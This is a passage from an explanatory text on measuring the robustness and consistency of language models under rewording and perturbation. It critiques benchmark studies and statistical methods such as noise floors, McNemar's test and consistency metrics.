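Twelve of their classifiers had almost the same all-variants accuracy, but the pictures were visibly different. An asymmetry measure from one set of pictures ranged from 0.007 to 0.047. The team also collected more than 600 networks and trained other models to judge the pictures automatically.

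Comparing only confidence can miss a changed answer. If a classifier is 90% sure that an upright image shows a cat and 90% sure that the rotated one shows a dog, the difference in confidence is zero. The tester therefore also needs to compare the answers.

The same idea works for text. The invented figures below show how often two systems change their answers between four densities of typing errors.

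| Densities compared | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% and 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% and 30% | 4% | 0% |
| 0% and 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 10% and 30% | 8% | 10% |
| 0% and 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Mean | 6.7% | 6.7% |

A drifts steadily as misspellings increase, while B changes abruptly when somewhere between 10% and 20% of words are misspelled. A clinic whose patients misspell fewer than 10% of their words should probably prefer B, even though B's mean is no better than A's.

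### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied most of these measures to paraphrases. They tested 13 models, from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, with deterministic decoding. The questions came from SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods), GSM8K (989 maths problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder ones).

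GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. It followed hints such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone. A paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

- It could share less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
- GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that it asked the same thing.
- An entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

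Five people checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

Each answer on the two factual benchmarks was labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows the measures for a weak and a strong model on TruthfulQA. The "majority label" is the most common label across the wordings of a question.

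| Measure | Qwen-3 1.7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 16.9% | 76.3% |
| Mean accuracy over paraphrases | 18.3% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 16.9% | 75.1% |
| Mismatch: original label differs from majority label | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Original right, majority not right | 33.8% of right originals | 5.8% |
| Original not right, majority right | 6.9% of the other originals | 13.5% |
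| All-variants accuracy | 7.0% | 58.5% |
| Any-variant accuracy | 37.4% | 85.7% |
| Chance that two random paraphrases get different labels | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (0 if all labels match) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average share of the most common label | 86.1% | 92.8% |

One minus pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen paraphrases give different results, if the same paraphrase can be chosen twice. With *k* paraphrases, multiplying this chance by *k* / (*k* − 1) gives the chance for two different paraphrases.

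Qwen-3 1.7B is exactly as accurate on the original questions as under the majority label, but its labels differ on 23.12% of the questions. The published rates are enough to reconstruct the counts for its 385 questions.

| | Majority right | Majority not right |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 43 | 22 |
| Original not right | 22 | 298 |

The 22 losses and 22 gains cancel, as they can in a table for a single pair. They make up about half of the 89 mismatches. The other 45 are switches between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which matter because a user would rather hear "I don't know" than a falsehood. The 23% mismatch rate therefore overstates how often the model switches between right and wrong. On MATH-500, which has no third label, Qwen-3 0.6B switched between right and wrong on 23.3% of the 129 problems, with 18 losses and 12 gains.

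A comparison with a majority label also doesn't reflect what a user sees, because a user normally asks once. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80.6% to an average of 77.3% on the paraphrases, but the majority label was right 82.1% of the time because voting corrected the scattered errors.

Across all models and benchmarks, mean accuracy over the paraphrases stayed within 7.3 points of original accuracy. Faghih and colleagues also found that larger Qwen-3 models were more stable and that letting a model reason at length usually helped. With long reasoning, mismatches for Qwen-3 8B fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. These comparisons are rough because the number of questions scored also changed, for example from 382 to 262 for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA.

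Some of the published figures conflict. In the main results, GPT-4.1's answers got at least two different labels on 21.0% of TruthfulQA questions. But any-variant accuracy minus all-variants accuracy is 27.2%, which is the share of questions answered correctly on some variants and not others, and each of those questions must have at least two labels. These figures can't all describe the same set of answers. GPT-4.1's all-variants accuracy on GSM8K is 70.0% in one of the paper's tables and 87.2% in another, so it is best not to rely on the strict scores for that benchmark.

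If the 7.6% disagreement between people and filters on GSM8K paraphrases consists of bad paraphrases that the filters accepted, it could explain the whole 3.3 to 6.4 point fall in mean accuracy on that benchmark. Bad paraphrases would affect strict measures even more, because each problem had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the bad ones were scattered independently, only about half of the problems would have none (0.924<sup>8.44</sup> is 51%). They probably cluster on awkward problems, which would leave more than half unaffected.

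Faghih and colleagues tested this by accepting only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They conclude that the pattern survives, and it does for the weak models, with GPT-3.5's mismatch rate going from 12.7% to 12.8%. But the strong models' rates fell considerably, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. One would expect this if some of the original paraphrases were faulty, because invalid pairs distort the scores of consistent systems most.

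### Whether one right answer shows latent knowledge

Any-variant accuracy is often far above original accuracy. Faghih and colleagues interpret the difference as "latent knowledge", which the model has but fails to retrieve under some wordings. They argue that lucky guesses are unlikely in free-text answers. For example, someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city has thousands to choose from.

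But a model that doesn't know an answer usually chooses among a few plausible candidates rather than guessing evenly among thousands. If it has a 10% chance of giving the correct answer under each wording, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>) of being right at least once over eight wordings. Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that is wrong all eight times still has an 8% chance of getting credit.

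The majority labels also give reason for caution. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 originally failed to answer correctly, 44.8% got a correct answer on at least one paraphrase, but the majority label was correct for only 13.5%. For most of the questions with a correct answer on some paraphrase, that answer was not the most common result, and a user without an answer key would have had no way to pick it out.

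Faghih and colleagues tried to use the latent knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. The share of correct answers on part of SimpleQA rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, and three other models also became less accurate on the questions they attempted. For these four, the gain looks more like extra guessing than better retrieval. GPT-4.1 improved slightly on both measures.

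A better test would be to ask the original question eight times with random sampling and compare the two any-variant scores. If eight paraphrases produce many more right answers than eight repeats, the wording is helping the model retrieve something. If they produce about the same number, the extra attempts are enough to explain the result. Even then, "knowledge" seems too strong a word for an answer that the model gives once in eight tries. Any-variant accuracy measures what a system can produce, which is useful if something else, such as a proof checker, can recognise the right answer.

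### Fifteen perturbations of six benchmarks

*Brittlebench* covers more kinds of change. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of the perturbations alter words or spacing, three add characters at both ends of the prompt, three add context such as a persona, and three are paraphrases. They tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples.

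| Model | Unchanged | Worst single perturbation | Best single perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 72.2%, runs of spaces | 80.1%, spaces at both ends |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7%, typos | 74.8%, spaces at both ends |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0%, typos | 81.4%, spaces around punctuation |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 62.0%, quotation marks | 78.5%, spaces at both ends |
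| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4%, typos | 76.1%, blank lines |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9%, typos | 66.7%, blank lines |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 54.2%, quotation marks | 67.0%, paraphrase |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 21.9%, quotation marks | 46.7%, paraphrase |

Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of perturbations by its largest drop. The group that alters words has six members and the others have three, so it has twice as many chances to produce a large drop. Typos still look harmful for every model, but small differences between groups mean little.

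The validity check may also have missed invalid questions. A language model judged 2,400 altered questions and found that only five had lost essential information, but on a smaller sample it agreed with human annotators only 94% of the time. Because the model accepts nearly every question, the annotators must have rejected a fair number of the questions it accepted, perhaps 6%. If the annotators were right, invalid questions could account for much of Claude's 4.3-point drop under typos.

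To separate hard questions from fragile ones, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the scores. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of variants in which the system gets case *i* right. Then

> total variance = variance of *p*<sub>i</sub> across cases + mean of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

The variance of *p*<sub>i</sub> is large when some cases are consistently easier than others. The mean of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) is large when the system sometimes gets the same case right and sometimes wrong. Their brittleness score is the second quantity divided by the sum of the two. In the grid of five questions, the two quantities are 0.1350 and 0.1125, so brittleness is 0.1125 / 0.2475, or 45%.

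Brittleness was roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. Because it is a ratio, it has to be read together with accuracy. A system that is right 98% of the time on every case, with independent errors, has no consistently hard cases, so its brittleness is 100%. It would still be better for most purposes than one with 20% brittleness and 60% accuracy.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of the comparisons. This criterion is easy to meet, because a ranking counts as changed if just one pair of neighbours swaps places. With six models, one such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The average correlations for most perturbations were between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to two or three swaps. Quotation marks (0.67) and blank lines (0.63) disturbed the order much more. Some of the swaps may be due to chance.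 The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are only 1.7 points apart on the unchanged questions, and a rerun alone might reverse them on some benchmarks.

### The noise floor

Romanou and colleagues ran each question once per perturbation. They acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs, and they call their figure for that effect an upper bound. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding and don't report rerunning the unchanged questions, although a model's outputs can vary between runs even with deterministic decoding.

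Random variation can be large. If a system answers a question correctly on 90% of runs, two independent runs of the identical question disagree in correctness with a probability of

> 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

This is the noise floor for that question, so if a tester found that 18% of such answers changed after rewording, that would not be evidence that the wording mattered.

As a control, the tester runs the unchanged input again, with the same settings and at about the same time as the transformed one. Tran's tool includes a transformation that returns the text unchanged, so the control can go through the same code as the transformed inputs.

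It isn't enough to subtract the noise floor from the measured disagreement. If the success rate is *p* on the original and *q* on the transformed case, the two disagree with a probability of

> *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The terms *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are each half the noise floor of their own version, and only (*p* − *q*)² comes from the difference between the versions. If rewording lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%, the disagreement is 26%, of which 25 points are noise and 1 point is the effect. Subtracting only the original's noise floor would leave 8 points instead of 1. Because a serious ten-point loss in accuracy hardly changes the disagreement, the tester should use repeated runs to estimate *p* and *q* directly.

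Even that takes many runs, because with 20 runs of each version, a question with a true success rate of 90% in both would show an average difference of about 7 points by chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang ran each version 20 times, so they subtracted an estimate of this random variation from their instability scores.

Reruns also show how many of the original successes were lucky. Suppose the tester rewords 800 questions that the system answered correctly on the first run, and the system gets 700 of the reworded questions right. If it also gets about 700 right when rerun on the original wording, there is no sign that the rewording did any harm. The tester should compare the reworded results with this rerun, not with the first run, which was used to select the questions.

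### Uncertainty and significance

A grid of 1,000 cases with 24 variants each produces 24,000 answers, but they aren't all independent. If accuracy is 80% and the system tends to get a case right in all its variants or wrong in all of them, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.3 percentage points. Treating every answer as independent would give 0.26 points, which is nearly five times too small.

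Resampling by case avoids this mistake. The tester draws 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants and runs of each case together. The tester then recalculates the measure, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several cases come from one template, the tester should draw whole templates instead.

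Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks, which estimates how much the result might change with another choice of benchmarks. Claude's largest drop under altered words was 6.5 points, with a range of 4.2 to 10.1. GPT-5's drop under added characters was 0.8 points, with a range of 0 to 10.9. Neither range covers the uncertainty from the choice of cases within a benchmark or from a single run.

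To test whether a transformation changed accuracy, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at losses and gains:

> χ² = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains)

If the transformation has no effect on accuracy, a changed case is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 110 losses and 50 gains, χ² is 60² / 160 = 22.5, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about two of every million tests. With 80 losses and 80 gains, χ² is 0 even though 160 cases changed here too, so the test does not detect instability when gains and losses cancel.

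The same formula can test for instability if the tester has a rerun. Suppose that, compared with the first run, 90 cases changed correctness only in the transformed version and 40 changed only in the rerun. If the transformation had no effect, the transformed run would be another rerun, and the two counts should be about equal. But χ² is 50² / 130 = 19.2, so the transformation caused more changes than chance would.

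Romanou and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written-out reasoning. The answer with reasoning was right on 3,413 questions where the direct answer was wrong, and the reverse happened on 1,454. They report a χ² of 787.71 with a continuity correction. The total of 83,870 questions may include the same question under several perturbations, in which case χ² overstates the evidence, though a difference this large would surely still be significant. The test compares accuracy, not robustness. Perturbations still lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning, compared with 2.79 without it.

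### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

A model can also appear to change its answer when the scoring program fails to read it. Suppose the program looks for the answer inside a particular pair of tags. If added quotation marks lead the model to leave out the tags, the program records an error even if the model chose the right option.

Something like this probably happened in *Brittlebench*, where a filter accepted only an option written inside the required tags. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.1% on the unchanged questions and 10.7% with quotation marks added. Random guessing would score about 20% or more on questions with four or five options. Unless the model was avoiding the right options, about half of its outputs or more must have contained no answer that the filter could read. This formatting failure would matter to a clinic whose software depends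 on the tags, but the clinic could fix it without improving the model's grasp of the question.

The maths results suggest the same. Romanou and colleagues report 53.8% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B on unchanged GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues report 77.8% for LLaMA-3 8B, an older and much smaller model. Qwen3-32B scores 65.1% in one study and 94.2% in the other. These gaps are more likely to come from differences in prompts or in how the answers were read than from differences in ability. When added characters cut Qwen3-32B's score to 20.5%, Romanou and colleagues attributed the fall to unstable reasoning, but a more lenient scoring program might have found many of the missing answers.

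On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, altered words reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The scores here are accurate, but the programs failed because the models copied the damaged spelling into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code could not run. A specification that kept the edits out of variable names would have produced a very different result.

Rerunning the unchanged input exposes random scoring errors but not those that depend on the wording, because the scoring program will read the answer to the original correctly every time and misread the answer to the transformed case every time. To find the wording-dependent errors, the tester has to save the full outputs, count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and score everything again with a different program. Faghih and colleagues took a similar precaution on the factual benchmarks by using four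 language models as graders and accepting a label only if at least three agreed. Reading a few dozen of the changed pairs by hand is slower, but it can also catch mistakes that all the graders share.

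## Why a consistently wrong system is stable but of little use

Suppose a system answers "B" to every four-option question. If each letter is correct equally often, the system is right 25% of the time. When a tester rewords the questions and leaves the options unchanged, the system answers "B" again, so its answer consistency is 100%, the most that even a perfect system could score.

Correcting for chance agreement doesn't expose the problem. The system always answers "B" and gets the same 250 of 1,000 questions right in both wordings, so Cohen's kappa for its right and wrong answers is 1, the maximum. If the tester calculates kappa from the letters instead, the formula divides zero by zero, because the agreement expected by chance is already 100%.

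A system that always answers B is easy to catch without an answer key. Every answer has the same letter, and reordering the options changes the content of most of its answers. It is much harder to catch a system that has one fixed misconception but whose answers vary sensibly from question to question.

### A misconception that survives rewording

Suppose the clinic's assistant treats all jaw pain as a dental problem. A patient writes that his jaw aches and he has broken out in a cold sweat. These can be signs of a heart attack, but the assistant labels the message "not urgent". If he rewords the message, the assistant makes the same mistake because the new version still mentions his jaw.

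Running the system several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help either. With two possible labels, voting reduces errors that the system makes less than half the time, but it makes errors that occur more than half the time even more frequent. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

| Chance of the wrong label on one run | Majority of 15 runs is wrong | Majority of 101 runs is wrong |
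|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | almost always |

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if a language model repeats the same wrong answer when sampled several times. In its tests, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. Suppose a small model gives inconsistent wrong answers to 20% of questions and self-consistent ones to 10%. If the rates for a larger model are 5% and 10%, the self-consistent share of errors rises from one third to two thirds, and checking for consistency would catch a smaller share of the errors.

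The paper tested four types of error-detection method, and all of them had trouble with self-consistent errors. But different models often made different self-consistent errors, and the paper's proposed detector worked better because it also used the internal activity of a second model. For the clinic, this suggests that one answer from a different model may be more useful than fourteen more from the same model. The second model won't help if it learned the same misconception as the first.

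### When a stable error is useful

A stable error is easier to deal with than an erratic one once someone has noticed it. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of success on every task. They consider the stable agent far more manageable, because its developers can investigate the tasks it fails and put safeguards around them. The clinic could send every message that mentions a jaw to a nurse, but it would have no similar safeguard against an assistant that mislabels one message in ten at random.

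A stable error also makes a repair easier to test. If the assistant always mislabels the message about jaw pain, one correct label after a change to the prompt is good evidence that the change worked. If it mislabeled the message only 10% of the time, it would probably have given the correct label without the change. The developer would then need 29 correct runs in a row for the chance of getting that result without any improvement to fall below 5%.

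But stability doesn't help anyone notice the error. Until a clinician reads one of these messages, everyone with the same symptoms gets the wrong label, even if they write again. A patient who writes twice to an erratic assistant has a reasonable chance of getting the right label at least once.

### What disagreement proves

Consistency does say something about errors, but only in one direction. If a question has one correct answer and rewording doesn't change it, two different answers must include at least one error. Let *I* be the inconsistency rate (the share of pairs with different answers), *E* the error rate on the original cases and *E*′ the error rate on the transformed ones. Adding up over all pairs gives

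> *E* + *E*′ ≥ *I*
>
> and therefore ( *E* + *E*′ ) / 2 ≥ *I* / 2

The mean error rate is at least half the inconsistency rate. The invented model with 80% accuracy on both versions changed 21% of its answers, so a tester without an answer key could still conclude that it was wrong at least 10.5% of the time.

The system was wrong 20% of the time, 9.5 points above the bound. Seven of those points come from the 70 questions in 1,000 on which it chose the same wrong option twice, which adds error but no inconsistency. The other 2.5 points come from the 50 questions on which it chose two different wrong options, because the bound counts only one of the two errors.

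With more than two variants, the tester can get a better lower bound on the error rate than half the pairwise inconsistency. At most one of the different answers to a question can be correct, so the share of wrong answers is at least 1 minus the share of the most common answer. In the grid of five questions and four wordings, question 5 got the answers B, C, A and D, so at least three of the four were wrong. Averaged over the grid, this bound is 25%, while half the pairwise inconsistency is 20% and the true error rate is 45%. Question 4 adds nothing to either bound because the system gave the same wrong answer in every wording.

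Faghih and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA show how loose the bound can be with real models. On an average question, the most common label accounted for 92.8% of GPT-4.1's labels, so at least 7.2% of its responses were not correct. The true figure was about 26%. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a weaker model that mostly repeated its failures, the bound was 13.9% and the true figure was about 82%.

The argument fails for questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a city in France", because two different answers can both be right. It also fails for invalid pairs, where the rewording changed the correct answer. If a share *u* of the rewordings did this, the inconsistency on valid pairs could be as low as *I* − *u*, and the guaranteed mean error falls to (*I* − *u*) / 2.

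High accuracy limits how often a system's answers can change, but answers that never change (*I* = 0) can have any error rate from 0% to 100%. A system that gives the same answer on 95% of pairs can still get every four-option question wrong.

### Whether robustness should include correctness

Researchers disagree about whether the system that always answers "B" should count as robust. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, say that it should. They take it as a postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy and that a classifier with a constant answer is always maximally robust. Their basic measure for a case *x* is

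> ρ(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) ]

where *x*′ is a randomly changed version of *x*. For a constant system, this probability is 1 for every *x*.

Their reason is that the literature contains apparently contradictory findings, for example on whether robustness and accuracy conflict. They trace these contradictions to different ideas of what robustness is. Separating the two properties does not mean that they conflict, and the framework includes a result that connects them. If α is the original accuracy, ε the probability that a change alters the correct answer, and δ the probability that it alters the system's answer, then

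> accuracy after the change ≥ α − ε − δ

After a transformation, a system can get a case wrong that it originally got right only if the correct answer changed or its own answer did. If the system was 90% accurate, and the transformation changed 2% of the correct answers and 5% of the system's answers, its accuracy afterwards must be at least 90% − 2% − 5% = 83%. For the system that always answers "B", neither kind of answer changes, so its perfect robustness guarantees only that its accuracy won't fall below the original 25%.

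Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, also want a robustness metric that doesn't depend on how well a model performs its task. They point out that a constant classifier and a perfect one are both unaffected by changes to the data, yet accuracy after the change would rank them very differently. Their alternative, Posterior Agreement, compares the probabilities that a model gives each option before and after the change. For *N* cases with *K* options each, it comes to

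> PA = max over β of (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log( *K* × Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(*j*) × *p*′<sub>i</sub>(*j*) )

Here *p*<sub>i</sub>(*j*) is the probability of option *j* for the original case *i*, and *p*′<sub>i</sub>(*j*) is the probability for the changed case. The number β makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter, and the metric uses the value of β that gives the highest agreement. With four options, the score runs from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39, and both the perfect system and the constant one get the maximum score. The metric can detect a change in the model's probabilities before any answer changes. It also needs no labels, which Carvalho and colleagues consider useful in fields such as medicine, where labels are scarce.

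Rabanser and colleagues keep the two properties apart in their tests of AI agents. They run each task several times and calculate

> outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The formula is a rescaled form of agreement. Two runs have the same outcome with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, a task can get these scores:

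| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails every task five times out of five gets full marks. It doesn't have to fail in the same way each time, because the formula uses only whether each attempt succeeded. An agent that booked five different wrong flights would get the same score as one that booked the right flight every time.

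Rabanser and colleagues' reasons come mainly from engineering. Flight software and nuclear reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time, because a good average is of little use if nobody can predict the next response. The researchers also answer the objection that capable agents will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that today's agents are well short of that and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail.

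Users need correct answers. An agent that immediately gave up on every task and reported 0% confidence in its work would get perfect scores for outcome consistency, for taking the same path each time and for predicting its own failures. It would also break no rules, but nobody would want to use it. Its robustness would be undefined, because the accuracy ratio would be 0/0. Freiesleben and Grote similarly say that robustness presupposes generalisation.

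The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tibo and colleagues write that people ultimately want robustness to improve accuracy under some conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating reliability scores as sufficient grounds for deployment. Measuring consistency and accuracy separately makes it easier to find what is wrong with a system, because a fixed misconception and an erratic output need different remedies. But a clinic told that a system is "robust" will probably assume that its labels are mostly right. A supplier should therefore say whether "robust" means that the label stays the same or that it stays correct, and give the accuracy in either case.

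### What 15 agents showed

Rabanser and colleagues ran the 15 models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 web and file tasks, and τ-bench, with 26 usable customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, even though they turned off random sampling wherever they could.

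Some of the results show how the formula gives high scores to repeated failure. Several models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks than on its easier ones, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is probably because the models failed the hard tasks every time. Smaller models were also often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but repeated failure by the smaller models may also be part of the reason.

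The formula can even lower an agent's score when the agent improves. If an agent goes from no successes in five runs to two, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. This probably doesn't explain the slow improvement in overall reliability, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of that score, but it makes outcome consistency hard to interpret on its own. It would be clearer to report the shares of tasks on which the agent always succeeds, always fails, and sometimes succeeds.

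Five runs per task also give an erratic agent some undeserved credit. With *K* runs, the expected score is

> (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

For a task that the agent completes exactly half the time, this is 0.2 rather than 0.

### How far consistency and accuracy go together

The dispute would matter little in practice if accurate systems were always consistent and inaccurate ones always erratic. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested this on 34 language models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini reword each one five times. On average, the models were consistent on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark, meaning they chose the same option for the original and all five rewordings.

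Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models keep giving the same answer because they barely understand the question, though they admit that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong.

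Six of the weakest models probably chose the same option number almost every time. Four of them, from three families, have identical scores on all six benchmarks: 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%. The other two differ from them by one point on one benchmark. Random guessing is an unlikely explanation, because on a benchmark with nearly 12,000 questions it would almost certainly score between 24% and 26%, and these models scored 22% or 23%. If they did repeat one option, their scores would then reflect how often it was correct, which varied between benchmarks. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a number and using "1" as its example.

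This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it would solve the puzzle. A model that ignores the question is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. The negative correlation among small models may therefore come largely from a few systems like the one that always answers "B", and be weaker evidence about small models that do use the question.

Accuracy can also rise while consistency falls in the same model. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each question in five ways and take a majority vote. Among models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across the wordings fell by about 7%.

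Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found a much closer link. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) to answering difficult science questions (GPQA). They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two phrasings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (including no noise) and two sampling temperatures. They counted an example as robust only if all 24 answers matched.

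Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness was 81% to 94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, so researchers may be able to spend less effort measuring it separately.

High accuracy alone doesn't explain this. If a model's errors were independent, it would get all 24 configurations right 48% of the time at 97% accuracy, 14% of the time at 92% and practically never below 80%. The models beat this baseline by an average of 43 percentage points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

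Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on particular examples, as expected when a model answers nearly the same question 24 times. A model that always misjudged the same 3% of reviews would have 97% accuracy and 100% consistency. But even on IMDB, the real models gave different answers to 6% to 19% of reviews in at least one configuration, so mastering a task didn't make them fully stable.

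The 92.4% figure also mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. Average accuracy ran from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, so much of the relationship must come from easy tasks getting stable answers. This pattern supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' main claim but is less useful to someone choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, for instance, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy, but robustness was 78% for the larger model and 56% for the smaller one.

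A stronger counterexample appears in results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took from ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables. On its FinQA dataset of financial questions, these models scored:

| Model | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.63 |

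On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the worst performance of the 14 models and the highest robustness. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on an example varies between versions of that example, so a model that scores zero every time gets the highest possible robustness score. The correlation between performance and robustness on FinQA, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.6 without this model and about −0.1 with it.

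Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, attacks or agents with tools, and they caution against extending their conclusions to these cases. Their robustness score also includes ordinary random variation, since both temperature settings allowed it and they had no separate noise floor. Even so, their findings are compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' results, because the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were far from mastering their tasks. Together with Lunardi and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that consistency is a reasonable sign of quality in a system already known to be accurate, but in a system of unknown accuracy it could equally mean that the system repeats its mistakes.

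### An older way to separate the two

Researchers on image classifiers faced a similar problem before chatbots became common. When a new training method raised accuracy on altered or unfamiliar images, its inventors would call the model more robust, although it might simply have become a better classifier in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 models in 213 conditions and proposed a correction for this.

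They first plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary models on the standard test set against their accuracy on a new one, and fitted a trend. This gave a baseline *b*, the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. "Effective robustness" is how far a model exceeds that expectation:

> effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − *b*( standard accuracy )

In one of the paper's examples, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate there. But suppose the baseline predicts 70% for the first model and 80% for the second (these two numbers are invented). The first model's effective robustness is then +5 points, and the second's is −4 points.

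Because a method can improve effective robustness while making a model worse, Taori and colleagues added "relative robustness", the change in accuracy on the new set compared with the same model without the method. In their tests on one set of video frames, models trained to resist small adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were more accurate on those frames than their standard accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the same models without that training.

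Effective robustness alone wouldn't rule out a constant answer either. If the baseline predicts 15% accuracy on the new set for a model with 25% standard accuracy, a system that always gives the same answer and scores 25% on both sets has an effective robustness of +10 points. Fitting the baseline also requires many comparable models, which a clinic testing one assistant doesn't have.

### Combining the two measures

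The system that always answers "B" still scores 62.5% if we average accuracy and consistency, which is the most obvious way to combine them. The table compares this system with two more useful hypothetical ones, each tested on 1,000 questions in two wordings.

| System | Mean accuracy | Answer consistency | Average of the two | Right in both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "B" | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |
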